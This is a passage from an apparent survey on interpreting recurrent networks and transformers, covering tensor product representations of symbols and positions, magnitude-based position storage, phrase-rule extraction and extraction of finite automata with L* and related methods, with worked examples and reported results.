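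Testing for shortcuts requires the true symbol for each image, at least in the test data. *Time to Reason* (2026) reports such a test for two DFA-based methods, one of them NeSyA, and for its own method, ∂LTLf, which applies fuzzy logic directly to the temporal formula. All three identified the symbols almost perfectly when there were two types of symbol. With four types, their accuracy remained high at every sequence length, and ∂LTLf did best on the hardest combinations of long sequences and complex formulas. The accuracy of two purely neural networks fell towards chance as the number of symbol types grew.

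The neural networks' failure is not surprising, since they never received the rule that connects the names to the labels. The results for the other three show that a temporal rule and labels for whole sequences can be enough to learn the right symbols. These results do not extend to rules with unremovable shortcuts. Under F a ∧ F b, the labels are the same whether the names are correct or swapped, so which of the two a network learns may depend on its random initial weights.

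## 2017 to 2026: relations between symbols and positions in the hidden state

Some tasks require a recurrent network to store the position of each symbol as well as its identity. To repeat a sequence, for example, the network must have different hidden states after reading ab and ba. A finite automaton that describes this memory needs a separate state for every possible sequence, because each requires a different output. For sequences of up to six decimal digits, including the empty one, that is 1,111,111 states. A description with ten digits, six positions and a way to combine them is far shorter.

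In the muddy children networks of 2003, each relation between agents' knowledge had its own unit or link. An ordinary recurrent network has no such units, so researchers have looked for relations in the hidden vector as a whole.

### Tensor product representations

Paul Smolensky proposed a way to put symbols and their positions into one vector in 1990. Each symbol has a vector f, and each position, or more generally each role, has a vector r. To bind a symbol to a role, we multiply every component of f by every component of r, which gives a matrix called the tensor product, f ⊗ r. The representation of the whole sequence is the sum of these matrices:

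T = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

Take the symbols a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 1), and the roles r₁ = (0.6, 0.8) for the first position and r₂ = (−0.8, 0.6) for the second. The role vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal, meaning that r₁ · r₂ = 0. This is the representation of ab:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a ⊗ r₁ | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.6 |
| b ⊗ r₂ | −2.4, 1.8 | −0.8, 0.6 |
| sum T | −1.8, 2.6 | 0.4, 2.2 |

Written as a hidden vector, T is (−1.8, 2.6, 0.4, 2.2), and none of the four numbers alone represents a symbol or a position. We find the first symbol by taking the dot product of each row of T with r₁, a step called unbinding. The results are −1.8 × 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.8 = 1 and 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2, so the first symbol is (1, 2), which is a. The binding of b contributes zero because r₂ · r₁ = 0. Unbinding with r₂ gives (3, 1), which is b.

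The word ba has a different representation, (1, 3, −1, 2). If both positions shared one role vector, ab and ba would have the same sum, a "bag of words" that records only how many times each symbol occurs.

The role vectors only need to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors with two components can therefore distinguish at most two positions in this way. The roles need not be orthogonal, but if they are not, unbinding uses a different set of vectors.

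### Roles in the architecture

In *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations*, Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2017) built this binding into the tensor product recurrent network (TPRN). They used the TPRN to replace the LSTM units in one layer of an existing system that finds answers to questions in Wikipedia passages.

For each word, the TPRN computes weights over 100 symbols and 20 roles from that word and its output for the previous word. It uses these weights to sum the symbol vectors and, separately, the role vectors, and outputs the tensor product of the two sums. An extra term in the training objective favours weights that select a single symbol and a single role. Each output therefore binds one word to one role and does not hold the whole sequence.

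The symbols and roles have no meaning before training. Palangi and colleagues interpreted the roles afterwards by looking at which words in the questions used them:

| Role | Interpretation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | determiner | 96% of the words that strongly activate it are determiners; 70% of the occurrences of "a", "an" and "the" activate it |
| 17 | predicate | 82% of the words that select it are verbs or adjectives; only 4% of verbs select it |
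| 10 | plural | every "areas" is above the cut-off and every "area" below it |
| 6 | subject | 111 of 124 occurrences of "he" and all 77 of "they" are above the cut-off; 1 of 27 of "him" and none of 34 of "them" are |

These roles are closer to grammatical categories than to places in the word order. A word in role 17 is probably a verb or an adjective, but most verbs are in other roles. For role 6, Palangi and colleagues used one cut-off for "he" and "him" and another for "they" and "them", so the neat separation partly depends on their choice of cut-offs.

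The symbols helped explain why the network mistakenly answered "Time Lord" when asked what type of TV show *Doctor Who* is. The network used symbol 52 for all 1,062 occurrences of "who" as an opening question word. It also used symbol 52 for the "Who" in the show's title, and its answer would suit a question about a person.

Palangi and colleagues write that this readability does not reduce performance. Their network gave exactly the right answer to 66.6% of the test questions, compared with 67.1% for the original system. However, this network had 600 symbols, 100 roles and an additional gate, so the result does not show that the smaller network they interpreted is equally accurate. Tang, Smolensky and de Sa (2018), in *A Simple Recurrent Unit with Reduced Tensor Product Representations*, went further and built both binding and unbinding into every step of a recurrent unit.

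### Looking for roles in ordinary networks

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations*, asked whether networks without built-in roles learn something equivalent. They trained pairs of gated recurrent networks (GRUs) on sequences of one to six digits. In each pair, an encoder reads the sequence and passes its final hidden state to a decoder, which must reproduce the sequence from that vector alone.

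The test begins with a guess about the roles, such as "first, second, third". McCoy and colleagues then fit symbol vectors, role vectors and a final linear transformation so that the resulting sums match the encoder's hidden states as closely as possible. They give these sums to the decoder in place of the encoder's hidden states, without retraining it. The substitution accuracy is the share of sequences for which the decoder still produces the correct output.

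They tried six role schemes and four tasks. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the left and right ends. The accuracies are averages over five networks:

| Role scheme | Roles of the digits in 3116 | Copy | Reverse | Interleave | Sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left to right | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| right to left | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| bidirectional | (0,3), (1,2), (2,1), (3,0) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
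| neighbours | #_1, 3_1, 1_6, 1_# | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| place in a tree | L, RLL, RLR, RR | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| bag of words | the same for all | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

The networks seem to keep only as much information about order as their task requires. Networks that copy mainly encode each symbol's distance from the start, and networks that reverse encode its distance from the end. Sorting does not depend on the original order, and for that task a bag of words describes the hidden state almost as well as any other scheme.

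No role scheme fitted well when McCoy and colleagues combined a left-to-right network with a right-to-left network in both the encoder and the decoder. These networks copied only 83% of the sequences correctly, so they may not have learned a reliable way to store order.

The results were weaker for four existing encoders of English sentences. McCoy and colleagues trained classifiers on the original encodings and counted how often their predictions stayed the same when the fitted encodings replaced the originals. On three of the four tasks, bag-of-words roles did about as well as structured roles. The fourth task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On this task, tree roles preserved 76% and 67% of the predictions for the two tree-based encoders, compared with 58% and 49% for bag-of-words roles, a gain of 18 percentage points in both cases.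 McCoy and colleagues call the gains modest, though they are sizeable.

This test cannot detect information about word order that the classifier ignores, so they also compared encodings directly. With left-to-right roles, "I see now" minus "I see" should equal "you know now" minus "you know", because both differences leave only "now" in third place. With right-to-left roles the equation fails, since adding "now" changes the role of every other word. All four encoders came closer to satisfying the equations for structured roles than the equations for a bag of words, so their encodings contain some information about order.

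*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to other architectures, including transformers. Bidirectional roles reached an average accuracy of at least 97% for every architecture on copying, reversing and interleaving letters. The neighbour scheme did worse throughout, although it has 729 roles and the bidirectional scheme has 21, so a good fit takes more than a large number of adjustable vectors.

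McCoy and colleagues also fitted tensor product representations to the vectors that seven large language models produce for the full stop after a sentence. For sentences with varied syntax, a separately trained decoder often reconstructed the sentence better from the fitted vectors than from the model's own. They suggest that the fit removes noise from an imperfect tensor product representation. If so, the description is less noisy than the network, much as the ten-state automaton made none of the errors of the network it came from. Such a description scores higher on substitution accuracy because that measure counts correct outputs rather than fidelity to the network.

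### Position stored as magnitude

Giving every position its own directions uses up dimensions of the hidden state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from a set of 30, which gives 270 combinations of symbol and position. A network with only 48 hidden units still repeated 95% of the sequences correctly, and one with 64 units repeated 97%.

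Csordás and colleagues concluded that the small networks represent a symbol by the same direction in every position and store its position as the magnitude. They call this an "onion representation". In their toy model, the first symbol has scale 1 and each later symbol has 0.4 times the scale of the one before. With a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the word aba is represented as 1·a + 0.4·b + 0.16·a = (1.16, 0.4).

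To decode this vector, the network outputs the symbol with the largest component, which is a. It then subtracts a, leaving (0.16, 0.4), and outputs b, which now has the largest component. Subtracting 0.4·b leaves (0.16, 0), which gives the final a. The method works because, when the factor is below 0.5, the later symbols together can never outweigh the current one. The network can subtract the right symbol because it receives each output as its next input.

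A linear read-out compares a weighted sum of the components with a threshold. To see why it fails, consider all words of three symbols. Their two components always add up to 1.56, so the first component is enough to describe the vector:

| Word | bbb | bba | bab | baa | abb | aba | aab | aaa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.56 |
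| Second symbol | b | b | a | a | b | b | a | a |

On these words, a linear read-out is equivalent to a single cut in the middle row. No single cut separates the words whose second symbol is a from those whose second symbol is b, and the best cut classifies six of the eight words correctly. Once the first symbol has been subtracted, a single cut between 0.16 and 0.40 separates the two groups.

Consistent with this, a linear read-out that had to give the whole sequence at once reached 1% accuracy on the 64-unit networks, and a small nonlinear network reached 4%. A read-out that subtracts one symbol at a time reached 97%. Testing only the first two would have led to the wrong conclusion that the hidden state no longer contained the sequence.

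A read-out shows what information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Csordás and colleagues therefore edited the hidden state and checked whether the unchanged GRU produced the edited sequence. To replace the symbol in position j, they computed

h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (e_new − e_old), with sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b

Here e_new and e_old are learned vectors for the two symbols, ⊙ multiplies component by component, and g, γ, β and b are learned vectors that set the scale for each position. The alternative was to look for a separate subspace for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and copy its contents from a run on another sequence. The table gives the share of successful edits by number of hidden units:

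| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| one subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The magnitude edit also works on the largest networks, where every position has its own subspace, so its success alone does not prove that a network stores position as magnitude. Csordás and colleagues think the edit works there because its learned scales, which differ between components, can imitate the way large networks close some units early and others late. Two further findings support the claim that small networks store position as magnitude: subspace edits fail on them, and the gates that let new input into the hidden state close gradually and all together, so each new symbol is stored at a smaller magnitude than the last.

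To check whether the subspace edits failed because the search was weak, Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit networks that do not receive their own outputs during decoding. Without those outputs, the networks cannot subtract symbols one by one. The edits for pairs succeeded 95% of the time in these networks, so the search can find subspaces in a network of this size.

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied an LSTM that repeats English words as sequences of phonemes. Each new phoneme changed the hidden state less than the one before, as Csordás and colleagues had found. But the direction of the change for a given phoneme also rotated with position, and the directions for distant positions were almost orthogonal.

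Momeni and colleagues added a rotation to the edit, with an angle that grows with position. With the rotation, edits meant to turn a real word into a non-word succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 63% for the 2024 formula and 17% for the better of two subspace methods. The rotation helped only in combination with a scale that steadily shrinks, and adding it to the 2024 formula slightly lowered the success rate. The success rate rose to 87% when they left out non-words with three-phoneme sequences that never occur in the training words. The network therefore does not treat symbol and position as fully independent. These results all come from one trained network.

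Csordás and colleagues suspect that magnitude storage can also arise in state space models, but they tested only GRUs. For a linear state space model with fixed matrices, part of the answer follows from the equation. If xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ and the state starts at zero, the state after n symbols is

Buₙ + ABuₙ₋₁ + A²Buₙ₋₂ + …

Each symbol's vector is multiplied by a matrix that depends only on how long ago the symbol arrived. Whatever the model has learned, the result is a tensor product representation with right-to-left roles, followed by a linear transformation. If the recurrent matrix A multiplies every vector by 0.4, magnitude encodes position, and the latest symbol has the largest magnitude. If A also rotates the vectors, their directions turn as in the LSTM. If A moves each symbol into a new block of components, every position has its own subspace. Models whose matrices change with the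 input are not guaranteed to have this form.

### From stored relations to rules

A network that holds a complete record of its input could apply almost any rule to it. It might accept words in which some a is immediately followed by b, or words with an even number of a's, and the stored relation would be the same in both cases. An incomplete record limits which rules are possible. A network that holds only the count of each symbol (a bag of words) cannot tell ab from ba, so it can apply the second rule but not the first.

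More than one relation between symbols and positions can fit the same hidden states well. In their 2026 paper, McCoy and colleagues point out that bidirectional roles can imitate left-to-right roles perfectly, so the fitted description may contain distinctions that the network does not make. A good fit also does not show that positions have separate directions, because the role vectors may differ only in length. Momeni and colleagues therefore class magnitude storage as a compressed tensor product representation. The digit networks of 2018 had 60 hidden units, close to the sizes at which Csordás and colleagues found magnitude storage, although the digit networks had an easier task.

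Successful edits are better evidence because they show that the decoder relies on the stored relation. They do not show how the encoder computes it. The recurrent networks in these experiments were also trained on short sequences, so the storage scheme may fail on longer ones.

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, went from the hidden state to rules that predict the network's answer. An LSTM keeps a cell state c alongside its hidden state h, and at the last step T, h_T = o_T ⊙ tanh(c_T), where o_T is a gate. The final tanh(c_T) is the sum of the changes in tanh(c) at each word, so the score for a class i splits into one term per word. Exponentiating turns the sum into a product, in which word j contributes the factor

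βᵢⱼ = exp(Wᵢ(o_T ⊙ (tanh(cⱼ) − tanh(cⱼ₋₁))))

Here Wᵢ holds the output weights for class i. A factor above 1 counts in favour of the class. A refined version also accounts for how much of each contribution the LSTM's forget gates later erase.

Murdoch and Szlam then look for phrases of one to five words that consistently favour one class. A phrase's score is its average contribution to that class divided by its average contribution to the other. They rank the phrases by score and give each document the class of the highest-ranked phrase it contains. For restaurant reviews, one of the top positive phrases is "hidden gem". In LTL, the condition that a review contains this phrase is F(hidden ∧ X gem), which has the same form as "some a is immediately followed by b".

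For questions about films, the phrases contain a placeholder for a name. The phrase "written by" followed by a name marks that name as the writer, so the rule states a relation between a word and its place:

| Task | LSTM accuracy | Phrase rule accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp restaurant reviews | 95.3% | 86.5% |
| film review sentences | 87.3% | 76.2% |
| questions about films | 80.1% | 74.3% |

Murdoch and Szlam describe the gap on the film questions as an approximation error of less than 6%, but this gap is the difference between two accuracies and doesn't measure fidelity. For the Yelp reviews, which have two possible labels, the accuracies are consistent with a fidelity from 81.8% to 91.2%, and for the film review sentences, from 63.5% to 88.9%.

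Some of the rules' mistakes come from ignoring context. One film review praises a "gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess". The LSTM classes it as positive, but the word "mess" triggers a negative rule. The change in the cell state at "mess" depends on all the preceding words, while the phrase's score is averaged over every sentence containing it. The rule list also stops at the first match, so it cannot represent how one phrase changes the meaning of another.

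## 2018 to 2026: automata extracted from larger trained networks

Murdoch and Szlam's phrase lists don't capture how one word changes the effect of another. A finite automaton can, because its state can depend on everything it has read. But the grid method of the 1990s is infeasible for an LSTM of ordinary size. A two-layer LSTM with 100 hidden units per layer carries 400 numbers from one step to the next, including its cell states. Splitting the range of each number in two gives 2^400 grid cells, or about 10^120.

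In 2018, two groups published methods that avoid this problem. Both used L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which learns a DFA from the answers to queries about a language. Most of these queries can be answered by running a trained network.

### How L* works

L* needs a teacher that can answer membership and equivalence queries. A membership query asks whether a given word belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed DFA, called the hypothesis, accepts exactly that language. If it does not, the teacher returns a counterexample, a word that the hypothesis misclassifies.

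The algorithm keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a word and each column for a continuation, and the cell shows whether the word followed by the continuation is in the language. If two rows differ, some continuation distinguishes their words, so by the Myhill-Nerode theorem the words need different states. The upper rows become the states of the hypothesis. The lower rows extend each upper word by one symbol and give the transitions.

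For the language "some a is immediately followed by b", L* proceeds as follows:

1. The table starts with the empty word ε as its only upper row, the words a, b and c as lower rows, and ε as the only column. None of these words belongs to the language, so all the rows are equal. L* proposes a DFA with one state that rejects everything.
2. The teacher returns the counterexample ab. The hypothesis puts ε and a in the same state, but adding b to them gives b, which is outside the language, and ab, which is inside it. L* adds b as a column.
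3. The row for a now differs from the row for ε. L* moves a to the upper part and adds aa, ab and ac below.
4. The row for ab differs from both upper rows, so it moves up too, and L* adds aba, abb and abc.
5. Every lower row now equals some upper row. L* proposes a DFA with three states, and the teacher accepts it.

| Word so far | followed by nothing | followed by b | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | reject | reject | q0 |
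| a | reject | accept | q1 |
| ab | accept | accept | q2 |
| b, c, ac | reject | reject | same as q0 |
| aa | reject | accept | same as q1 |
| aba, abb, abc | accept | accept | same as q2 |

For example, the rows for ac and ε are equal, so the symbol c leads from q1 back to q0. L* has queried 17 different words and needed one counterexample. In Angluin's original version, every prefix of a counterexample becomes an upper row, and the algorithm must then also check that equal rows stay equal after each further symbol. *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019) works through this version for the language (ab)\*.

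A network answers a membership query by classifying the word, so L* learns the language the network accepts, including its errors. If the network has learned the looser rule "an a comes anywhere before a b", it accepts acb. The row for ac in the observation table then equals the row for a, so the extracted DFA stays in q1 on c.

Equivalence queries are the difficulty, because the network would have to be compared with the hypothesis on infinitely many words, and the network has no finite list of states to check instead. The two groups found different substitutes for these queries.

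### Checking the hypothesis against the hidden space

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, compare the hypothesis with a rougher automaton taken from the hidden space. They divide the space into cells and explore them breadth-first from the start vector, as Giles and colleagues did. At the same time they follow the hypothesis on the same words and pair each cell with the state it reaches. Two kinds of conflict can occur:

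- The network and the hypothesis classify a word differently. This word is a counterexample, and L* continues with it.
- A cell pairs with two different states of the hypothesis. L* always proposes a minimal DFA, so some continuation separates the two states. Weiss and colleagues add it to the words that led to the cell and run the network on the results. If the hypothesis is wrong about one of them, they have a counterexample. If it is right about all of them, the network itself distinguishes vectors that share a cell, so they split the cell.

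The one-unit network from the 1990s methods shows how a split works. The sign of its unit's value records whether a 1 has occurred. Suppose that the hypothesis is the correct two-state DFA and that the whole hidden space is one cell. The start vector, −0.995, and the vector after a 1, 0.995, belong to different states but share the cell. The network rejects the empty word and accepts the word 1, as the hypothesis predicts, so the partition must be wrong. The first split cuts halfway between the two vectors, at 0, which is the correct place. With the grid method, a bad cut stayed until someone tried another grid.

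In a large network, the first split cuts in two each of the ten dimensions in which the vectors differ most, giving up to 1,024 cells. Each later split adds one cell by drawing a curved boundary around one vector. Weiss and colleagues also give the teacher one accepted and one rejected word at the start, because the procedure could otherwise stop at a one-state automaton.

Every counterexample is real because the network has classified it, so the extracted DFA never has more states than the smallest exact DFA for the network, if one exists. It can have too few states, because the hypothesis and the partition may agree with each other when neither matches the network. In one experiment, the procedure accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

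### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues trained two-layer GRUs and LSTMs until they classified every training word correctly. They set a time limit of 30 seconds for the random languages below and 400 seconds for the last four tasks:

| Language | Network, units per layer | Extracted DFA | Example of a word the network wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| seven Tomita grammars | GRU, 100 | correct, in under 2 seconds each | none reported |
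| nine random languages with 10 states | GRU, 50 to 500 | 10 or 11 states in eight cases, 155 in one | none reported |
| balanced parentheses among letters | GRU, 50 | correct up to nesting depth 8 | a word with unbalanced parentheses |
| the digits 1 to 5 in order, among letters | LSTM, 100 | 118 states | aca11 |
| lists in a simplified data format (JSON) | GRU, 100 | 441 states | [S, |
| simple email addresses | LSTM, 100 | 134 states, barely better than chance | 25.net |

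The email network had made no errors on 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words, yet it accepted an address without an @ sign. The method found this error within seconds. Testing random words for 400 seconds found nothing beyond the example supplied at the start.

On the digits task, L* proposed the correct DFA after 9.5 seconds, and it took another 85 seconds to find that the network wrongly accepts aca11. The network had scored 100% on its training and test sets, so the correct DFA agrees with it on all 22,000 of those words, but so does a DFA with 118 states. An engineer who measured fidelity on the usual test data would have preferred the smaller, correct DFA and missed the fault.

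For comparison, Weiss and colleagues ran the older methods on their networks. The grid search, with one cut per dimension, did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states. For the email network, k-means clustering with up to 100 clusters returned an automaton that rejects every word.

Each irregularity in a network's behaviour can force L* to add states to the automaton. A network that has learned its language badly therefore yields a DFA too large to read, though the size is itself a sign of poor learning. *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (Dave, Giles and colleagues, 2024) found that L* extracted DFAs with more than 100 states from networks partly trained on Tomita grammars 5 and 6, whereas clustering produced DFAs close in size to the correct ones. The smaller automata may leave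 out the networks' errors.

### Testing the hypothesis on random words

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, replaced the equivalence query with random testing. They draw words from a chosen distribution and compare the outputs of the network and the hypothesis automaton. Any disagreement is a counterexample, and if there is none, they accept the hypothesis. The method is black-box because it does not use the network's hidden state.

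The number of words, r, follows from the probability of missing a bad hypothesis. A bad hypothesis disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of words from the distribution, so the two agree on a random word with probability below 1 − ε. If the words are independent, the probability that they agree on all r is below (1 − ε)^r, which is less than e^(−εr).

L* may propose many hypotheses, and every test is another chance for a bad one to pass. To keep the total risk below δ, the method allows a risk of at most δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second, and δ/2^i in round i. Requiring e^(−εr) ≤ δ/2^i and taking logarithms gives

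r ≥ (1/ε)(i ln 2 − ln δ)

The allowances δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … add up to δ. The real risk in each round is below its allowance, so the total risk stays below δ however many rounds there are. The test words must be new in every round, because L* has built the hypothesis to fit the counterexamples from earlier rounds.

With ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 74 words in round 1 and 199 in round 10, for a total of 1,366 over all ten rounds. Raising the confidence by lowering δ to 0.001 increases the first round only to 153 words, while lowering ε to 0.001 increases it to 3,689.

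A hypothesis that passes has a PAC guarantee that, with at least 95% confidence, it disagrees with the network on at most 5% of words from the test distribution. Even a poor hypothesis can meet this bound. For example, if a network perfectly recognises balanced parentheses mixed with the 26 letters, a hypothesis that is correct only up to nesting depth 1 disagrees with it on about 1 in 4,500 of all ten-symbol words, so it would almost certainly pass. In Weiss and colleagues' experiments, random testing stopped making progress at depths 2 and 3, while their method reached depth 8.

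### When no hypothesis passes

L* is guaranteed to finish only if the network's language is regular. According to *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Mayr and Yovine therefore limit the number of states and the length of the words L* can query. If the algorithm reaches a limit, its last hypothesis has failed on k of the r words tested.

Mayr works out what such a result still shows. At least r − k of the words produced agreement, and there are C(r, k) ways to choose which ones. If the true error exceeds ε, the probability of this result is therefore below C(r, k)·e^(−ε(r−k)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a new bound on the error:

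ε = (ln C(r, k) − ln δ) / (r − k)

For 3 disagreements among 199 words and δ = 0.05, the bound is 8.7%. This is conservative, since an exact binomial calculation gives just under 4%.

In one of Mayr's experiments, an LSTM misclassified 43% of the test words for the language it was supposed to learn. The automata extracted from it met the target of disagreeing with the LSTM on less than 5% of words, so they described the network accurately even though it had learned the language badly. But 20 runs produced six different automata, with 11 to 13 states. For another LSTM, 20 runs produced 11 automata with 4 to 27 states, and none met the 5% target. The automata differ because each run draws its own test words, so a reader who sees only one of them has little reason to attach much meaning to its individual states.

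A third LSTM had learned which sequences of actions are possible in an online shop, with one error in 16,000 test sequences. But it accepted an impossible sequence, in which a customer adds a product to the cart, empties the cart, looks up two more products and then buys. Most of the extracted automata correctly rejected this sequence, so an engineer who relied on them to check the network would have missed its error.

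### Weighted automata for graded outputs

A DFA can only accept or reject a word, but many networks output a score or a probability, which a weighted automaton can represent. It starts with a row vector, multiplies it by the matrix for each symbol in turn, and then multiplies the result by a column vector to get a score. The automaton layer in DeepDFA works the same way, except that its numbers are always probabilities, while a weighted automaton can use any numbers. For example, a weighted automaton can count the a's in a word by starting with the vector (1, 0) and changing (1, n) to (1, n + 1) at each a. A DFA can count them only up to a fixed limit.

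Early work by Ayache and colleagues, mentioned in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted weighted automata without equivalence queries. Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, adapted L* to weighted automata. To look for counterexamples, they fit a regression that predicts the automaton's state vector from the network's hidden vector. A poor fit shows them where to refine the regression or where to search. Weighted automata are less readable than ordinary ones because their state, like the network's, is a vector of real numbers.

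*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) extracts a DFA in which each state has a probability for every possible next symbol. The algorithm fills the observation table with the network's conditional probabilities and treats two rows as equal if their values differ by less than a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, the value 0.30 matches 0.38 and 0.38 matches 0.46, but 0.30 does not match 0.46, so the algorithm has to choose how to group them. The extracted automata predicted the networks' next symbols at least as well as general weighted automata and n-grams, which look only at the last few symbols.

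### Merging states and reading numbers

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, extract automata without equivalence queries. They run the network on a set of words and build a tree with one node for each prefix of those words. Each node stores the network's output and hidden vector for its prefix. They then merge nodes that have the same output and similar vectors, which reduces the tree to a smaller automaton.

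The method recovered faithful automata for all seven Tomita grammars. It worked better when training continued after the network had learned its language perfectly, because the extra training compressed the hidden vectors into tighter groups. A network can therefore score perfectly before its hidden state has settled. Kolen's objection to grouping hidden vectors by closeness still applies to the merging step.

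L* also requires a finite alphabet, because it needs a row for every state and symbol, but the inputs of many recurrent networks are measurements. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended state merging to such inputs. Each transition of their automaton is labelled with an interval instead of a symbol, or with one interval per dimension if the input is a vector. When two transitions between the same states merge, the new interval covers both of the old ones.

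They tested this on versions of the Tomita grammars with numbers from −10 to 10. Numbers below 0 play the part of one symbol and the rest play the part of the other. In the version of grammar 4, for example, a sequence must not contain three negative numbers in a row. The extracted automata agreed with the networks on every test sequence and had between one and four states. (These sizes are those of the minimal DFAs without the trap states.)

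These were easy cases, because all the networks had learned their task perfectly and the user told the algorithm in advance that the inputs divide at 0. If the chosen division is too coarse, the algorithm can detect this, because two sequences that look the same under it will have different answers, and the user can then try a finer one. For real sensor data, finding the division may well take most of the effort.

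### Nested structure

No DFA can recognise balanced parentheses to unlimited depth, so L* applied to a network trained on them produces larger and larger automata, each correct to one more level of nesting. Barbot, Bollig and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Tree-Automata Learning and A\* Search*, extract a grammar instead. They turn each well-matched word into a tree. Each opening bracket becomes a node with two branches, one for what is inside the brackets and one for the matching closing bracket and everything after it. A version of L* for trees then learns an automaton that reads these trees from the leaves upwards. They find counterexamples by searching through the network's hidden states.

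da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, replaced that search with random trees, using the same sample-size formula as Mayr and Yovine. Their version is black-box and therefore also works for transformers. They applied it to a small test case, a transformer trained by someone else to recognise balanced sequences of "(" and ")".

The original method never tests the network on a badly matched word, because it assumes that the network rejects all of them. Under this assumption, the extraction took 136 queries and returned exactly the grammar of balanced parentheses, with two rules. However, da Silva and Yovine found that the network accepted 33 of 78 badly matched words that the algorithm had ruled out in advance.

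They then let the algorithm use these answers, and it tried 12,001 badly matched trees. The network accepted the words of 9,535 of them. These figures show that the two-rule grammar misdescribes the network, but they do not estimate an overall error rate, because the trees tried depend on the course the algorithm takes. With only two kinds of bracket, the grammar implies only that the network accepts every balanced word, and a network that accepted every word would yield the same two rules.

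The new automaton has 53 states and also covers badly matched words. The grammar derived from it has 259 rules, most of them redundant. Da Silva and Yovine have no simple way to reduce it, because this class of languages generally has no unique minimal automaton.

### Transformers and language models

The partition of Weiss and colleagues, the regression of Okudono and colleagues and the merging of Merrill and Tsilivis all rely on a hidden vector of fixed size that the network updates at every step. A standard transformer has no such vector, because it keeps separate vectors for each symbol it has read, and their number grows with the input. L* with random testing needs only the network's outputs, so it can be applied to transformers without change.

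Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, used L* to extract DFAs from transformers trained on formal languages. Da Silva and Yovine studied a transformer with a two-symbol alphabet, but do not give its number of parameters. A second transformer, which could attend only to earlier symbols, rejected every non-empty word they tried, so its automaton had a single state.

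Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav show in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (Extended Version)* how to interpret a recurrent language model as an acceptor. This generally requires a rule that turns probabilities into a yes or no, such as a minimum probability for each symbol, and the choice of threshold helps determine the extracted language. Their 2019 method keeps the probabilities and needs nothing else from the model.

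Large vocabularies are a more practical obstacle. Each state in the observation table requires one lower row per symbol. For a language model with 50,000 tokens, a table with ten states and ten columns needs about five million queries, compared with 17 for the "a then b" language. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) extracted probabilistic automata from large language models by restricting what the models could generate, so the automata describe the models only within these restrictions.

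### Finite-state machines for control policies

A recurrent network can also control an agent. It then receives an observation at each step and chooses an action, so the natural description is a Moore machine, with an action for each state. Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2019), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted such machines from networks that play Atari video games:

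1. They train one small network to compress the policy's hidden vectors and another to compress its observations. The units in the middle layer of each round their values to −1, 0 or 1.
2. They insert both into the policy and continue training, so that it learns to play with rounded values.
3. They let the policy play and record each rounded state, the observation, the next state and the action.
4. They build a Moore machine from these records and minimise it.

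For a policy that played Pong perfectly, the extracted Moore machine had three states and ten distinct observations. Each observation leads to the same next state regardless of the current state, so the policy acts on the current observation alone, without using memory. The machine has three states only because a Moore machine attaches its outputs to states and the policy uses three actions.

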